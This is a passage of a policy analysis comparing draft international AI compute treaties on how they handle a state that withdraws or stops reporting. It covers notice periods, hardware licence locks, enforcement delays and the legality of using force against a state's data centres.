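None of the draft's fifteen articles covers suspension, so Norland's refusal to send registers would be a breach unless general treaty law excused it. But Norland may be better off breaching the treaty than leaving it lawfully.

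| | Norland gives notice of withdrawal | Norland stays and stops reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to other parties | 12 months | None |
| Its AI chips | It must hand them over or disable them before it leaves | It keeps them unless it obeys an order or others act |
| Inspections | It must cooperate for the whole year | It can turn inspectors away, in breach of the agreement |
| Protective Actions | Possible, with evidence of work towards superintelligence | Possible, with the same evidence |

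A government that wanted to build a banned system would choose the option in the last column. The terms for leaving are harshest on a state that follows the rules, so they may push a dissatisfied state towards suspension. The drafters could reduce this problem by requiring a state to disable its clusters once its register is, say, 30 days overdue, unless it lets inspectors count the chips. A state that was late only because it lacked staff could then keep its data centres running.

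The MIRI draft's exit clause also has a smaller gap, since it does not cover a state that gives notice, pauses it and later revives it, as North Korea did under the NPT. A state might try to use up eleven months of its notice, pause it, stay for several years and then claim that it has only one month left to dispose of its chips.

### Why one proposal allows 12 months and another 4

Finke recommends a notice period of only 4 months. He bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the limit before that country can overtake them. According to the Epoch AI figures that Finke uses, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around 4 months, while the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale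 site would take 12 months.

Suppose the outsider starts building a data centre on 1 January and matches the record by opening it on 1 May. If a member also gives notice on 1 January, a four-month notice period would free it from the limit on the day the data centre opens. With a 12-month period, the member would be bound for another eight months while the outsider trained whatever it liked.

The two periods differ because they guard against different states. Finke's is short because each extra month of notice would hold members back while a state outside the treaty grows. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to have time to find the departing state's chips, move them and check that none remain. They expect it to deal with outsiders through export controls and, if necessary, force. Finke's main reason for a short period depends on the assumption that members cannot reliably predict or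 prevent an outsider's growth.

Finke's figure also depends on how quickly members notice the construction. If they find the site six weeks after work began, they will be six weeks late. The period would need to be even shorter if builders became faster. Four months is already fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

A short notice period also gives the remaining parties less information. With 4 months' notice, Norland would owe only one or two more quarterly lists. Finke's recommendations do not include handing over any hardware, so Norland could leave and keep all its data centres.

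Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke bases this preference on the controversial withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. But the naval treaty allowed a party to end it with two years' notice, subject to a minimum term of around 14 years, and Japan eventually did so.

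Leaving out the withdrawal clause could also lead to violations. Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty. Without a lawful exit, a new government that opposed the agreement would have to either obey it or break it, and its partners might not get even the 4 months' warning. Finke's time limit would ease this pressure, because the agreement would end after five years unless the parties extended it by two years or agreed on conditions for relaxing it. A reluctant government could then wait for it to end instead of suspending its reports.

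### Proposals with milder pressure

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out an earlier draft treaty with the same 10²⁴ ceiling. Each state must "self-report the amount and locations" of large concentrations of advanced hardware. The article gives no schedule, so reports would have no due date. Parties would negotiate later over rules for outside investigators and an agency to enforce the treaty.

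The articles on monitoring and disputes in Miotti's draft treaty set no penalty for a state that stops reporting. If Norland stopped, its neighbours could consult it, negotiate or use other peaceful means that both sides accepted. They would also have to report evidence of suspected non-compliance, but the draft sets no consequence for such a report. The draft lists withdrawal among the subjects of its closing articles, but its summary of the treaty does not mention suspension.

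Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers could exceed a computing threshold only under strict oversight, including audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

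That power would work well against a company whose government supports the treaty, but it is harder to see how it would work against the government itself. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. If Norland's government ordered its institute to stop sharing results, foreign institutes could demand a pause but would have no inspectors in the country to enforce it. The network would also have had an important gap when they wrote, because China had no official national institute, although they cite research that found five Chinese bodies with similar functions.

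The same review describes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others that relies on trade. An International AI Organisation would certify whether states comply with agreed standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. Suppose Norland lost its certificate after it stopped reporting. Estmark would then have to limit its trade in AI products with Norland or risk losing its own certificate, even if it had no quarrel with Norland. CITES relies on similar pressure, though its trade suspensions are only recommendations.

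Trade limits would most hurt a country that sells AI products abroad or needs to buy them. They would hurt a country with a large home market less, and if the United States or China were uncertified, its customers might suffer more than it would. Deciding to remove a certificate could also take months, especially if the country blamed a late report on a technical problem.

| Proposal | Main pressure on a state that stops reporting | Who applies it |
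|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Orders to switch off or give up chips, then sanctions and possibly force | Technical body, Executive Council or a single state |
| Finke | Mainly damage to its reputation | Other governments |
| Miotti | Consultation and negotiation | The states in dispute |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A pause in AI development | Network of AI safety institutes |
| Trager and others | Less trade in AI products | All certified states |

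### Chips that need a partner's permission

Some researchers would build the penalty into the hardware. Finke describes a favourable scenario in which the members of an agreement hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt a partner's AI development by withholding a key. In the recommendations, Finke assumes that no such system exists.

Scher and colleagues, in their notes on withdrawal, suggest three ways a state that leaves could lose the use of its AI chips. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country shut the other's down permanently. Manufacturers could fit new chips with locks that stop them working unless several countries keep approving their licences. Or states could place their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty.

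The licences would suit a suspension best, because partners could start renewing them again when the reports resumed. If each licence lasted 30 days and Norland's partners stopped renewing them on the day its register became overdue, every chip with a working lock would stop within a month, without a sanctions vote or a bombing. Like snapback, this would happen by default, but the target would find it much harder to ignore.

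It is hard to decide who may refuse a renewal. If any one partner can refuse, Estmark could shut down Norland's data centres to win a dispute over fishing rights. Requiring all the partners to agree would let a single ally of Norland block the refusal. An overdue register would be a better trigger than either kind of refusal because it leaves governments less room for politics, although they could still argue over whether an incomplete register counted.

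The locks would not cover chips already in use unless engineers could refit them. Scher and colleagues think controls strong enough to resist a capable government would probably take two to five years to develop, and refitting existing chips might take another one or two. A country with its own chip factories could also expel inspectors from them and make chips without locks.

### How quickly would partners have to act?

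When a state announces that it will stop reporting, other states know at once, so better satellites and more inspectors add little to deterrence at that point, though they may still show what the state does next. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the methods their coalition uses to find covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". The state will weigh the likely response against its gain, as a company does when deciding whether to hide an incident, but the response also has to come in time.

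A modest automatic penalty can deter a state better than a severe one that depends on a vote. In an invented example, Norland expects to gain $100 billion from a forbidden AI project. Its partners threaten to impose losses of $400 billion, but Norland sees only a 20 per cent chance that they will act in time. Its expected loss is therefore $80 billion, which is too little to deter it. A penalty of $120 billion that is 90 per cent certain would deter it, because the expected loss is $108 billion.

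Iran's case gives some idea of how slow a vote can be. Iran adopted its law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025, and the agency's Board reported it to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, just over 14 months later. Setting this against Finke's figure for the fastest data centre is simple arithmetic:

14 months ÷ 4 months = 3.5

A builder that matched the record could have finished three data centres one after another in that time and half completed a fourth.

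The comparison is imperfect, because the Board's finding came before the law, the Board delayed on purpose and war interrupted the inspections. The 4-month build time is a record that most states could not match, and a finished data centre is not yet a dangerous AI system. But the Board's vote imposed no new penalty, so the wait for an effective response was longer than 14 months. Even the gigawatt-scale site, planned to take 12 months, could have been built in that time.

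A state that already has large data centres would not need to build anything. Suppose Norland turns inspectors away from a site with 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of 989 × 10¹² operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed. The time it needs to reach the MIRI draft's limit is:

10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

Norland could pass the limit before it had to acknowledge its neighbours' first complaint. Passing it would not in itself be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. But a run a hundred times larger would take only 29 days. Partners would need to respond within weeks, so the draft's deadlines of hours and days make sense.

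Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. They would instead gather chips in a limited number of declared sites, which others could disable more easily. They would also let the Council cap yearly chip production and control sales of chip-making equipment, partly so that no state could join, build an industry and leave with it. These limits have the advantage of working before any dispute begins.

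### Would the great powers sign?

The most obvious objection is that the United States and China would refuse such terms. Scher and colleagues agree that neither country was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development, and that their plan would give up America's lead. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers think no AI treaty is feasible in the near future because of geopolitical competition and the different policies of the United States, China and the EU. Those researchers prefer to build on voluntary standards and existing institutions.

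Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would accept sacrifices that now look absurd, and that states could reach an agreement in stages. The two powers would begin with joint declarations and limited sharing of information. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. Binding limits would come later. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage.

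The staged plan is more realistic than the full treaty, but it offers the least protection while trust is lowest. The exit terms and Protective Actions would come only with the final agreement, so a government could stop the early reports and face little more than criticism. If both governments believed that superintelligence might kill everyone, neither would have much reason to suspend its reports. The penalties matter most for a later government that no longer believes this, and today's leaders may hesitate to bind their successors so tightly.

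### Could states lawfully use force?

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and argues that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. States also cannot relax the Charter's rules through another treaty, because their duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under other treaties.

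The argument is weakest against a state that has left or never joined, because a treaty generally cannot impose duties on a non-member without its consent. The clause that keeps a former member exposed to Protective Actions therefore adds little to the coalition's legal rights and serves mainly as a warning to that state.

Using force could also start a wider conflict. Parties would promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action or treat it as a provocation, but a government that has already stopped performing its other duties may not keep that promise. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would risk a war between two nuclear powers over a system that might have been harmless.

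Scher and colleagues respond that states already use force against technologies they fear, whether or not the law allows it, and that written rules could limit abuse. Their draft bars territorial conquest and regime change, makes force a last resort and has the Council review each action. These restraints are sensible, but the Council's consensus rule would protect an American or Chinese attacker from censure. They cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks, and inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. Bombing may delay a project but also end the reporting that would show whether it has resumed.

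### Do harsh exit terms keep states out?

A government may prefer not to join a treaty if leaving would require it to surrender its data centres. Finke similarly says that governments are likely to want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly.

Scher and colleagues answer that outsiders would be no better off. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else. Outsiders would also face Protective Actions. If Norland imports all its chips, its choice would be between supervised data centres and almost none, so it might accept a duty to give them up on leaving.

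The threat of exclusion works only once a strong coalition exists. When the United States and China negotiate the first version of a treaty, no one is ready to exclude them if they refuse. The United States has great influence over the supply of advanced chips, and China has begun to build its own supply chain. The threat might bring in most other countries, but it cannot persuade the United States and China, because they would have to carry it out.
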